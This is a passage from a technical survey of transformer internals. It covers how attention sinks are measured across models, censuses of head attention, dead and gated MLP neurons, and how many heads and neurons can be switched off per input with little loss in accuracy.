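$$\alpha^{(\ell,h)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,1},\qquad \text{sink rate}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\alpha^{(\ell,h)}>\varepsilon\right]$$

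Here $A_{i,1}$ is the weight that token *i* gives to the first token, *L* is the number of layers, *H* is the number of heads per layer, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise.

Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, but they preferred 0.3 because it was fairly strict and the result did not depend too much on text length. In their tests, the rate tended to fall as texts got longer, and it fell more at higher thresholds.

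When Barbero and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts, they counted a head only if the first token got at least 0.8 of its attention on average. In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) went back to a threshold of 0.3 for a set of newer models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B at 0.3 and 0.4.

| Model | Threshold | Sink rate | Measured by |
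|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 92% | Gu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 97% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 99% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3 | 86–90% | Park and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, without its first layer | 0.3 | 70% | *What Makes Position Zero Special?* |
| Qwen3-4B, without its first layer | 0.4 | 61% | *What Makes Position Zero Special?* |
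| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% | Barbero and colleagues |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate is nearly twice as high at 0.3 as at 0.8, although the two studies probably also used different texts. The choice of layers also affects the rate. Leaving out Qwen3-4B's first 16 layers, instead of only the first, raises its rate at 0.3 from 70% to 85%.

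Barbero and colleagues take the rise from 46% to 78% as evidence that larger models need stronger sinks. Gu and colleagues found such a trend in only one of the five model families they compared, but at a threshold of 0.3 some families already have rates too high to rise much further. The larger models also have many more heads, so the number that are not strong sinks still grows about sixfold, from about 550 in the 8B model to about 3,500 in the 405B model.

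Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, with 5 billion tokens for each model. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, yet their validation losses were similar. In another set of runs, they changed only how the training texts were packed together and whether the texts began with a BOS token. The sink rate ranged from 28% to 91%, while the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70. Models of the same size with such similar losses probably don't differ this much in how many heads they can do without, so the sink rate probably doesn't measure that number.

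*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures attention to the first token instead of counting heads. In GPT2-Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most-attended token for 76% of head-query pairs. In Llama models, the second figure reaches up to 98%. The second measure is higher because a token can receive more attention than any other with well under half of the total.

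### A census of one model's attention

The sink rate covers only a head's attention to the first token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, also examined the rest of the attention in a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The census covers 102,400 queries on text from four Project Gutenberg novels, cut into 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. For each head and query, Oskin sorted the attention by the kind of token that received it.

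| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 59.8% |
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and their neighbours | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% | 2.3% |

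The sink category is broad. It includes the BOS token, the first 64 positions of the window, every newline, and any token that takes more than 5% of the window's attention. An important content word could meet the last condition, so 60% may overstate how much attention goes to tokens whose content the heads don't use. But distant commas and articles seem to serve the same purpose as sinks, since Oskin found that attention to them hardly helped predict the next word. Counting them as sinks would raise the total to about 67%.

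Oskin checked whether heads were reading anything useful from the sinks by taking a head's sink attention and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this did more damage than setting the head's whole output to zero. The sinks were therefore keeping a harmful average of ordinary values out of the residual stream, as the no-op account predicts.

Oskin describes attention within 64 tokens as routing that gathers information for the current position. To test this, Oskin took the 16 heads with the most attention of each kind and built a simple rule from them. The rule predicts whatever followed the current token at the place those heads attend to. Oskin then added each rule to a basic word-statistics forecaster and measured how much more often the forecast matched Mistral's top choice. Heads that attend to the current token, the previous one or those 9 to 16 back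 improved the match by at most 0.08 percentage points. Heads that attend to distant content improved it by about 1.6 points, compared with 0.96 for the best rule that chose the place without using attention.

This test detects only heads that point directly at the next word. A head that attends to "not" two tokens back could change the prediction substantially and still score zero. Oskin also sorted nearby attention by distance alone, so the category combines heads that always read the previous token with heads that select a nearby word for its meaning. Only the first kind is clearly infrastructure, and the census does not show how the 21% divides between them.

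Most heads also do several of these things at once. Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse, and the median head's largest category holds only 23% of its non-sink attention. Sorting whole heads into idle, routing and reading heads would therefore misdescribe nearly all of them.

Non-sink attention is spread unevenly across heads, but it isn't concentrated in just a few. The top 323 heads (32%) account for half of it, the top 619 (60%) for 80%, and the top 860 (84%) for 95%. The remaining 164 heads account for the last 5%.

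### Turned down more often than off

Oskin also counted how often each head abstains, which means giving at least 90% of its attention to sinks. A quarter of the heads abstain on 0.4% of queries or fewer, and the median head on 3.8%. Only the top quarter abstain on 22.6% or more. This may seem to contradict the finding that sinks get 60% of all attention, but a head can give sinks a large share on every query without ever reaching 90%. Here is an invented example with three heads and 100 queries:

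| Head | Attention to sinks | Average | Queries on which it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% on every query | 55% | 0% |
| B | 50% on 96 queries, 95% on 4 | 52% | 4% |
| C | 40% on 40 queries, 95% on 60 | 73% | 60% |

Sinks receive 60% of the attention overall, but the median head abstains on only 4% of queries. If the first token is the only sink, the sink rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.3 and 0% at 0.8.

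Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what such partial attention does to a head's output. If the sink's value vector is close to zero and the sink gets weight *a*, then

$$\text{output} \approx (1-a)\times(\text{weighted average of the other tokens' values})$$

The more attention a head gives the sink, the weaker the update it writes. A head that gives the sink 60% of its attention writes at 40% of full strength, and one that gives it 90% writes at 10%. Most of Mistral-7B's heads are weakened most of the time but fully off only occasionally. Three quarters of the model's heads give more than a tenth of their attention to ordinary tokens on at least 77% of queries.

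A head's volume can be turned down without sending attention to the first token, so a sink rate near zero does not mean that every head is active. Park and colleagues found rates near zero in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, two models with built-in alternatives to the sink token. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which absorbs attention without belonging to any token, and Qwen3.5 multiplies each head's output by a separate gate. Fu and colleagues averaged the equivalent of 1 − *a* for every head in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next, a related gated model. As in Llama-3.1-8B, some heads were consistently active and many were barely active.

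GPT-OSS presents a further complication because some of its layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens (*Before Attention Sinks Form*, 2026). Once the first token is outside the window, it receives zero attention by design, whatever the head would otherwise do. Less attention to the first token also doesn't necessarily mean more attention to distant content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two softmax models and found that the one with less first-token attention relied more on the end of its context.

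### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and spread to 18% of heads by the end. They did not appear when models trained for the same number of steps on much less data. Raising weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 18% to 41% and made the loss slightly worse, from 3.73 to 3.80.

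In larger models, sinks and useful attention patterns can develop at quite different times. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters through training and compared sinks with induction heads, which attend to whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In OLMo 1B, induction heads had formed by 23 billion training tokens. Sink heads made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens, 70% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion, and 81% at the end. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the order was the same but the share of sink heads rose more gradually. In all three models, the first sinks appeared in the middle or later layers, and the first two layers never had any.

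Xu's definition of a sink head is looser than Gu and colleagues'. It requires a head to give the first token at least 30 times as much attention as a typical other token, and more than any other pattern Xu looked for. If "typical" means the average, a head could qualify on Xu's 256-token test sequences with only about 11% of its attention on the first token. The timing is therefore more informative than the percentages. Xu found that some early induction heads later became sinks, and that the model's copying no longer depended on them.

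An older study, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024), suggests why sinks keep growing after a model has learned its task. The researchers trained a one-layer model on character sequences in which the next character usually depended only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. Its head learned to attend to the previous character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Two effects then reinforced each other. A small value at the first token made attending to it harmless, so training raised its attention score, and the extra attention pushed the value closer to zero.

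In a simplified version of this model, with the sink's value held constant, Guo and colleagues proved that the sink's score grows like half the logarithm of training time *t*. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, the ratio of the sink's weight to any other token's grows like $e^{\frac{1}{2}\ln t}=\sqrt{t}$. Training a hundred times longer would make this ratio ten times as large. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, attention to the first token and the period followed a similar pattern across checkpoints, rising quickly to between 90% and 100% while the value vectors of those tokens shrank. If this mechanism is general, the sink rate at a fixed threshold depends partly on how long a model has trained.

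### Heads that are idle on one text and active on another

Guo and colleagues also looked for heads in Llama 2 7B whose activity depends on the kind of text. Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 16, which Ran-Milo cites. Setting its output to zero hardly changes the loss on Wikipedia articles, where the head attends to the first token, but makes predictions much worse on code from GitHub. Someone who tested the model only on prose would count this head as idle and might delete it.

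A head can change where it attends partway through a text. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, found three induction heads in GPT-2 that put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token in ordinary text. Li then ran the model on random sequences that repeated once. The heads stayed on the first token during the first copy, but during the second they put up to 93% of their attention on the token to be copied.

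The total can stay constant while individual heads switch between idle and active. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate barely changed across 17 kinds of text, including code. But when nearly every head passes the threshold on every text, the total has little room to change, and it wouldn't show which heads had become more active. A count from one collection of text can't show that a head is always idle.

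Attention weights also leave out the length of the value vectors. A head that gives ordinary tokens only 10% of its attention can write as large an update as one that gives them all of it, if their values are ten times as long in the first head. This may be one reason attention patterns poorly predict which heads a model needs. Li tried to predict the damage from ablating individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B, using attention to the first token and many other statistics, but none of these statistics worked in any of the models. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports on the attention that special marker tokens gave to their own names in a small model with 448 heads. This attention was a fair guide to which layers mattered, but across individual heads its rank correlation with the effect of mean ablation was 0.01.

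## Counting neurons that never fire or do fixed jobs

MLP neurons hold most of a transformer's parameters. Unlike an attention head, a neuron can be inactive without a sink, because its activation can be zero. If the model's activation function produces exact zeros, idle neurons are easy to count by running a lot of text through the model and listing the neurons that never fire.

### Dead neurons in the OPT models

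Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the neurons that never fire in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron that doesn't fire outputs exactly zero. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, legal texts, medical abstracts, maths problems and code. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. The second half of the network had practically no dead neurons.

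The 70% figure applies to single layers. If 70% of the neurons in every layer of the first half had been dead, the share of dead neurons in the whole model would have been 35%. The true share is probably lower because only some layers reached 70%.

Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns, such as particular words. The number of such patterns is limited, so a large model can give many of them a neuron each. Later layers handle finer distinctions in meaning, which far outnumber the neurons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 350M model had no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it.

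### Neurons for single words and positions

Many live neurons in the early layers respond to a single word. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires at least 95% of the time when they appear. The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. One fires on "weather" in its various spellings. Its output raises the scores of "conditions" and "patterns", which often come next, and lowers the score of "weather" itself.

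More than 80% of the token detectors push the word that triggers them out of the residual stream while promoting candidates for the next word. Voita and colleagues inferred this by projecting each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary, which shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a given word. They did not remove the neurons to measure how much information about the current word would have remained without them.

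Other neurons respond to a token's position and largely ignore what the token is. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text, offset so that the ten together cover every position. Larger models have only coarser position neurons, such as ones that never fire in certain ranges of positions. When Voita and colleagues trained a 125M model without an explicit position signal, it still developed position neurons, but none with the regular pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found similar word and position neurons in GPT-2, which uses GELU. The word neurons were mostly in the first two layers and the position neurons in the first three.

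### Closed gates that still write

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most current models use GELU or SwiGLU and have no strictly zero activations. For moderately negative inputs, GELU falls as low as −0.170 and SiLU as low as −0.278. Counting dead neurons in these models therefore requires a threshold, and activations below it can add up.

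*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured the combined effect of neurons with closed gates in ten gated models. A gate is closed when its input is zero or negative, as it is for 62% to 83% of neurons at a typical token. SiLU turns a negative input into a small negative number, which multiplies the value from the neuron's up row. If the neuron's output column points roughly the same way as its up row, the neuron writes a small amount of the opposite of what it read.

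The effect is large over thousands of neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average MLP in the tested layers responded to the previous layer's update by adding an opposing vector about half as long. This damping disappeared when Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the MLP's closed-gate values to zero.

Closed gates mostly shrink the previous layer's update regardless of its content, so this part of their work is infrastructure. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested an earlier interpretation, that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, by replacing the previous layer's update with a random vector of the same length. In the nine models where adjacent layers measurably opposed each other, the next layer damped the real update only 1.11 to 1.26 times as much as the random one.

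Trained models still depend on closed-gate values. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training two models while gradually reducing these values to zero. The loss ended up 0.165 higher in one and 0.341 higher in the other, which corresponds to 18% and 41% higher perplexity. Small models that never had these values could match the loss of ordinary ones, but needed about 50% more training text.

The negative range of a few neurons also matters for grammar. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative inputs of a small group of neurons to zero, which raised perplexity substantially and sharply lowered scores on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside this group left grammar largely intact.

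Some newer models still produce exact zeros. According to *Training nGPT* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, which gives zero for every negative input. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the MLP activations in the related Nemotron-H-8B are zero. Systems that skip neurons at run time can exploit the zeros at a given token, but the figure doesn't measure how many neurons never fire, since every neuron could be firing on 7.3% of tokens.

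### Counts that use a threshold

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models. They called a GELU or SiLU neuron dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their test data. In Phi-2, which uses GELU, 21.5% of first-layer neurons were dead. This is close to the 23% they found in OPT-6.7B, where they counted a neuron as dead only if its activation was always exactly zero. At most 0.05% of first-layer neurons were dead in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models, which use SiLU. The middle and last layers had almost no dead neurons in any model.

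Singh and Sajjad attribute the low counts to SiLU, but the threshold may also contribute. GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero for all inputs below about −1.5, while the corresponding cutoff for SiLU is about −3.5. This test would therefore count a SiLU neuron as alive even if its input always stayed between −3 and −1 and its gate never opened.

A threshold relative to the rest of the layer avoids this problem. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). They counted a neuron as dead if its activations were typically below 5% of the layer's median size and it had less than 1% of the average leverage on Muon's update, meaning that Muon would hardly change its input weights. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with a GELU gate, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons met both conditions,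 nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer were dead, while the small experts in later layers had no dead neurons.

Dewulf and colleagues attribute the problem to the optimizer. Under Muon, a neuron with small gradients also gets small updates, so it never becomes useful enough to receive larger ones. A variant of Muon that gives every neuron an equally large update left no dead neurons in their own models.

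In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU and a penalty on large activations, which produced dead neurons as a side effect. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 30% of the neurons never fired during a training step of about a million tokens.

| Model | Activation | Test for "dead" | Part of the model | Dead | Measured by |
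|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | ReLU | Always zero, over 20 million tokens | Some early layers | Over 70% | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | Always zero | First layer | 23% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | GELU | Always within ±0.1 | First layer | 21.5% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | SwiGLU | Always within ±0.1 | First layer | 0.05% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Mistral-7B | SwiGLU | Always within ±0.1 | First layer | 0.02% | Singh and Sajjad |
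| Rnj-1 | GELU gate | Small activations and small updates | All layers | 1.1% | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Gated | Small activations and small updates | First layer | 28.6% | Dewulf and colleagues |
| 1.5B model with activation penalty | ReLU gate | Always zero, about 1 million tokens | Average over layers | Over 30% | Cetin and colleagues |

Reviving dead neurons seems to improve performance very little. Cetin and colleagues revived almost all of their dead neurons by repeatedly nudging the neurons' gate weights back towards random starting values. The loss barely changed, from 2.297 to 2.298, and average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%. In a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Dewulf and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 56.0% with the Muon optimizer and 55.5% with the simplest variant that prevents dead neurons. Their preferred variant, Aurora, reached 57.2%, but it also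 computes the updates differently, so the gain may not come from the extra live neurons.

### Does "never fired" mean "does nothing"?

In a ReLU model, deleting a neuron that never fired on a test corpus changes nothing on that corpus. Whether it would change anything on other text depends on how rare the neuron's trigger could be. Suppose a neuron fires on average once in 100 million tokens, independently at each token. The chance that it stays silent through a test of 20 million tokens is

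$$\left(1-10^{-8}\right)^{2\times 10^{7}}\approx e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$$

A test on 20 million tokens would label 82% of neurons that fire once per 100 million tokens as dead. Yet OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so each of these neurons would have fired about 1,800 times during training if the training text was similar to the test text. Having a 95% chance of seeing such a neuron fire requires about 300 million tokens. If a neuron stays silent for 20 million tokens, one can be 95% confident only that it fires less than about once per 6.7 million tokens. Real triggers are even easier to miss because they come in clusters. A rare name, for example, tends to appear many times in one document and nowhere else.

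Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test text. This is plausible, since many live neurons in the same layers respond to only a handful of tokens. In Rnj-1, however, 99.8% of the dead neurons were dead on all four datasets, which covered web text, maths and code. These neurons are therefore unlikely to specialize in one of those subjects, but a neuron that responds only to a language missing from all four datasets would also appear dead. Dewulf and colleagues call the result preliminary because, in a finished model, it is hard to tell a dead neuron from one with a stable job.

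Inactivity on a small sample is much weaker evidence that a neuron never fires. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B factual questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at the last token. Of the neurons that were inactive on a given question in all ten languages, fewer than 10% were inactive on every question. They warn that pruning apparently inactive neurons could damage a model.

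The weights alone can sometimes prove that a neuron never fires. LayerNorm gives a vector with *d* entries a length of at most √*d*. If we fold LayerNorm's gain and bias into the neuron's input weights *w* and bias *b*, the neuron's input is at most √*d* ‖*w*‖ + *b*. If this bound is negative, a ReLU neuron cannot fire on any text. A positive bound does not establish whether the neuron fires, because real text may never produce a vector that activates it.

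### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron does a basic job that every model needs, it should reappear when the same model is trained again from different random starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in five versions of GPT-2 trained this way. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other versions and kept the highest correlation from each version. They then subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons achieved, averaged the results across versions, and called a neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

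These percentages do not measure infrastructure. Some universal neurons track position, but others respond to content, such as single letters, plurals, medical text and places in Canada. The remaining neurons, 95% or more, may also do some of the same work in each model, since several neurons may share a job and each model may divide it differently.

Gurnee and colleagues found one group that does look like infrastructure, 105 neurons that respond to the BOS token. If they are all in GPT-2 medium, they make up 8% of its universal neurons but 0.1% of all its neurons. Most of the neurons with the largest weights also respond to this token. These neurons may help to build the massive activation and the attention sink at this token, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

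### Classifying the fixed jobs

Position neurons count as infrastructure because they do the same thing at a given position regardless of the text. They supply information about order that other parts of the network can use.

A token-erasing neuron is harder to classify, though as a whole it does task computation. Removing a word that later layers no longer need resembles infrastructure, but the neuron fires only for particular words and also promotes words likely to follow them. Both effects come from the same output column, so deleting the erasing would also delete the prediction.

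It is also unclear whether gated models erase words in the same way. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 gated models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen the direction they detect, and only those in later layers tended to remove it, whereas OPT's erasing neurons are in the first half of the model. But the weights alone do not show what a gated neuron does, because a strengthening neuron reverses its effect when its gate is closed, as it is at most tokens.

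Neurons that are true duplicates are redundant parts by the definition used here. Gurnee and colleagues consider that some apparent duplicates may differ on rare inputs, average out each other's errors, or be left over from earlier in training. Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, could also produce duplicates, because splitting output weights between two neurons lowers the penalty on those weights. Two output columns of length 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one column of length 2 has a penalty of 4, although the second neuron's input weights add a penalty of their own.

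Counts of duplicate neurons are hard to turn into a share of the network. Singh and Sajjad found 907,352 pairs of neurons in Phi-2 with a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value, against 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. But about 1,350 neurons in one layer, all correlated with each other that strongly, would produce Phi-2's total. Correlation also ignores activation size, so two nearly inactive neurons whose tiny activations rise and fall together would count as both dead and redundant.

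## Switching off heads and neurons one input at a time

Attention patterns and activation counts can suggest that a head or neuron is idle, but testing whether the model can do without it takes an intervention. Permanently deleting it is a harsh test, because a head that is idle on prose may be active on code. Several groups have instead switched off whatever looked idle on the current text or token, without changing the weights. They could switch off half or more of the neurons this way, but in recent models only about an eighth to a fifth of the heads.

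### The first estimates

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran each text twice through OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. In the first pass they recorded which heads and MLP neurons produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. The predictions stayed similar with up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons left out. They report that, in total, this leaves out about 85% of the parameters in the attention and MLP blocks. Averaging the two figures, weighted by parameter count, would give 90%, so 80% and 95% are probably best cases.

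The neuron figure is less surprising than it looks, because most neurons in these ReLU models output zero at any given token, and skipping a zero changes nothing. The result for heads is more surprising. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that heads with small outputs tend to spread their attention almost evenly over the text. If *n* value vectors of length *v* point in unrelated directions, their average is about $v/\sqrt{n}$ long, so a head that averages 100 tokens evenly writes an update about a tenth as long as one that picks a single token. Such a head has a small output without using a sink, so counting attention to the first token would miss it.

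The two-pass test saves no work because it starts with a full run of the model. To get a real speed-up, the researchers trained small predictors that use one layer's input to guess which parts a later block will need. OPT-175B then generated text more than twice as fast as with NVIDIA's standard software, with no loss of quality. The idle parts therefore depend on the context regularly enough to be predicted.

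### Two definitions of an idle head

The most systematic study of heads is by Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They compared 12 rules for deciding which heads are idle, in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One is the first-token rule behind the sink rate. The rule that worked best, called HONOR in an earlier version of the paper, ignores attention weights and measures how long the head's output is compared with the other heads in its layer:

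$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert o_{h,i}\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert o_{j,i}\rVert}<\tau$$

Here $o_{h,i}$ is the weighted average of value vectors that head *h* computes at token *i*, *N* is the number of tokens, and *H* is the number of heads in the layer. With τ = 0.1, the rule selects heads whose outputs are less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. Dividing by the average matters because vector lengths change with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

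The formula measures the output before the matrix $W_O$, which could still shrink it or make two heads cancel. In three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured it after that matrix. They could zero about the same share of heads, 8.3% compared with 8.6% when measuring before it.

The two rules mostly select different heads. When each rule picked about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads with the shortest outputs were also among those with the strongest first-token attention. Two unrelated rules would overlap on about 10% by chance. The rules differ partly because the first token is not always the sink. In Qwen2.5-7B the sink tends to be the second token, and OLMo-2 has more than one sink token.

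### Zeroing the quiet heads

For each text, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored the heads as the model ran and set the output of every selected head to zero. They varied the thresholds so that each rule removed up to about 30% of the heads, and they removed heads at random as a baseline. The main test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option exam questions. They also used PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the share of heads they could zero while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's.

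| Benchmark | First-token rule, average | Best other rule, average | Best other rule, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% | 5.8–20.6% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% | 8.0–20.9% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% | 11.5–28.7% |

The "best other rule" is whichever of the remaining 11 rules did best on that model, chosen after seeing the results, so these averages are somewhat inflated. They are still far below the share of heads that have a sink. Nearly 90% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass the usual sink threshold, but only 17% of heads could be zeroed on MMLU. That 17% holds between 2% and 3% of the model's parameters.

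Many of the zeroed heads also had outputs that weren't near zero, so they weren't dormant in the strict sense. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, the output-length rule needed a threshold of 0.457, so some of the selected heads were writing updates almost half as long as their layer's average. The first-token rule needed a threshold of 0.077, so some of the heads it selected gave the first token only about 8% of their attention. It's not surprising that removing those heads did harm.

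The share of heads that can be zeroed also seems to depend on things other than idleness. The later training stages that turned OLMo-2-7B into a chat model hardly changed the distribution of head scores, but the share that could be zeroed on MMLU rose from 8% in the base model to between 19% and 21% in the later versions. On PIQA, the first-token rule could remove no heads from Llama-3.1-8B but 31% from its chat version, although the two models have much the same attention patterns. These jumps suggest that the share partly reflects where an uneven accuracy curve happens to cross the 1% line.

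On all three benchmarks, the model scores the given options in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that when a model generates text, wrongly zeroing one head can ruin everything that follows. The 12% estimate therefore applies to answering exam questions, and the figure could be lower for writing.

### Neurons in gated models

In gated models few neurons output exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which small values to drop. At each token, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* keeps a layer's largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction *p* of the layer's total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *p* is 0.8, the first two are kept and the other four are dropped. The paper then lowers *p* until average accuracy on nine benchmarks falls by 1%, and calls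 the share of zeros at that point the critical sparsity.

| Model | Neurons zeroed per token, base model | Neurons zeroed per token, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, though the trend is uneven in the Qwen family. The share of zeros a model tolerates also depends heavily on the task. In LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model, that share ranged from 51% on WinoGrande to 83% on PIQA.

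These figures use a neuron's full activation, which is the gate's output multiplied by the value from the up row. Choosing which neurons to switch off by the gate's output alone works much less well. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated zeroing only 28% of its gate values, even though gates are closed at well over half of the neurons in a typical gated model. This fits Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that neurons with closed gates still write something the model relies on.

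Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, help explain why so many neurons can be skipped. In the Qwen3-8B layers they examined, a few activations are large and most are close to zero, roughly following a Laplace distribution. For that distribution, dropping the smallest fraction *p* of the activations keeps this share of their summed squares:

$$\frac{1-p}{2}\left(a^2+2a+2\right),\qquad a=-\ln(1-p)$$

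Dropping 70% of the neurons keeps about 88% of the squared length of the layer's activation vector. In real models, dropping this many neurons, chosen from their exact activations, raised perplexity by less than 3% in most cases. If 12% of the squared length is missing, the vector is off by about 35% of its length ($\sqrt{0.12}\approx 0.35$). The small rise in perplexity therefore shows that the model tolerates a fairly large error, but it doesn't show that the dropped neurons contributed nothing.

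Exact activations are available only after the model has done most of the computation, so Prox first estimates them with less computation, using compressed weights and only the larger inputs, and then computes the selected neurons exactly. The paper's sparsity levels are measured as computation saved, after subtracting the computation used for the estimate. The paper's formula for computation gives the share of neurons skipped at each level, shown here with average scores on six benchmarks.

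| Computation saved | Neurons skipped | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 76.1 | 70.1 |
| 40% | 62% | 75.7 | 69.7 |
| 50% | 70% | 74.6 | 70.1 |
| 60% | 70% | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| 70% | 77% | 68.6 | 63.4 |

Llama-3-8B loses almost three points between the 50% and 60% levels, even though the number of skipped neurons stays the same and only the estimate gets cruder. That loss comes from skipping the wrong neurons. At the 50% level, an older method that selects neurons by the gate alone skips 75% of them, not many more than Prox, but Llama-3-8B scores 44.1 instead of 70.1. Any measurement of how many neurons a model can spare on an input therefore also depends on how well they were chosen.

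### Part of the loss is a constant

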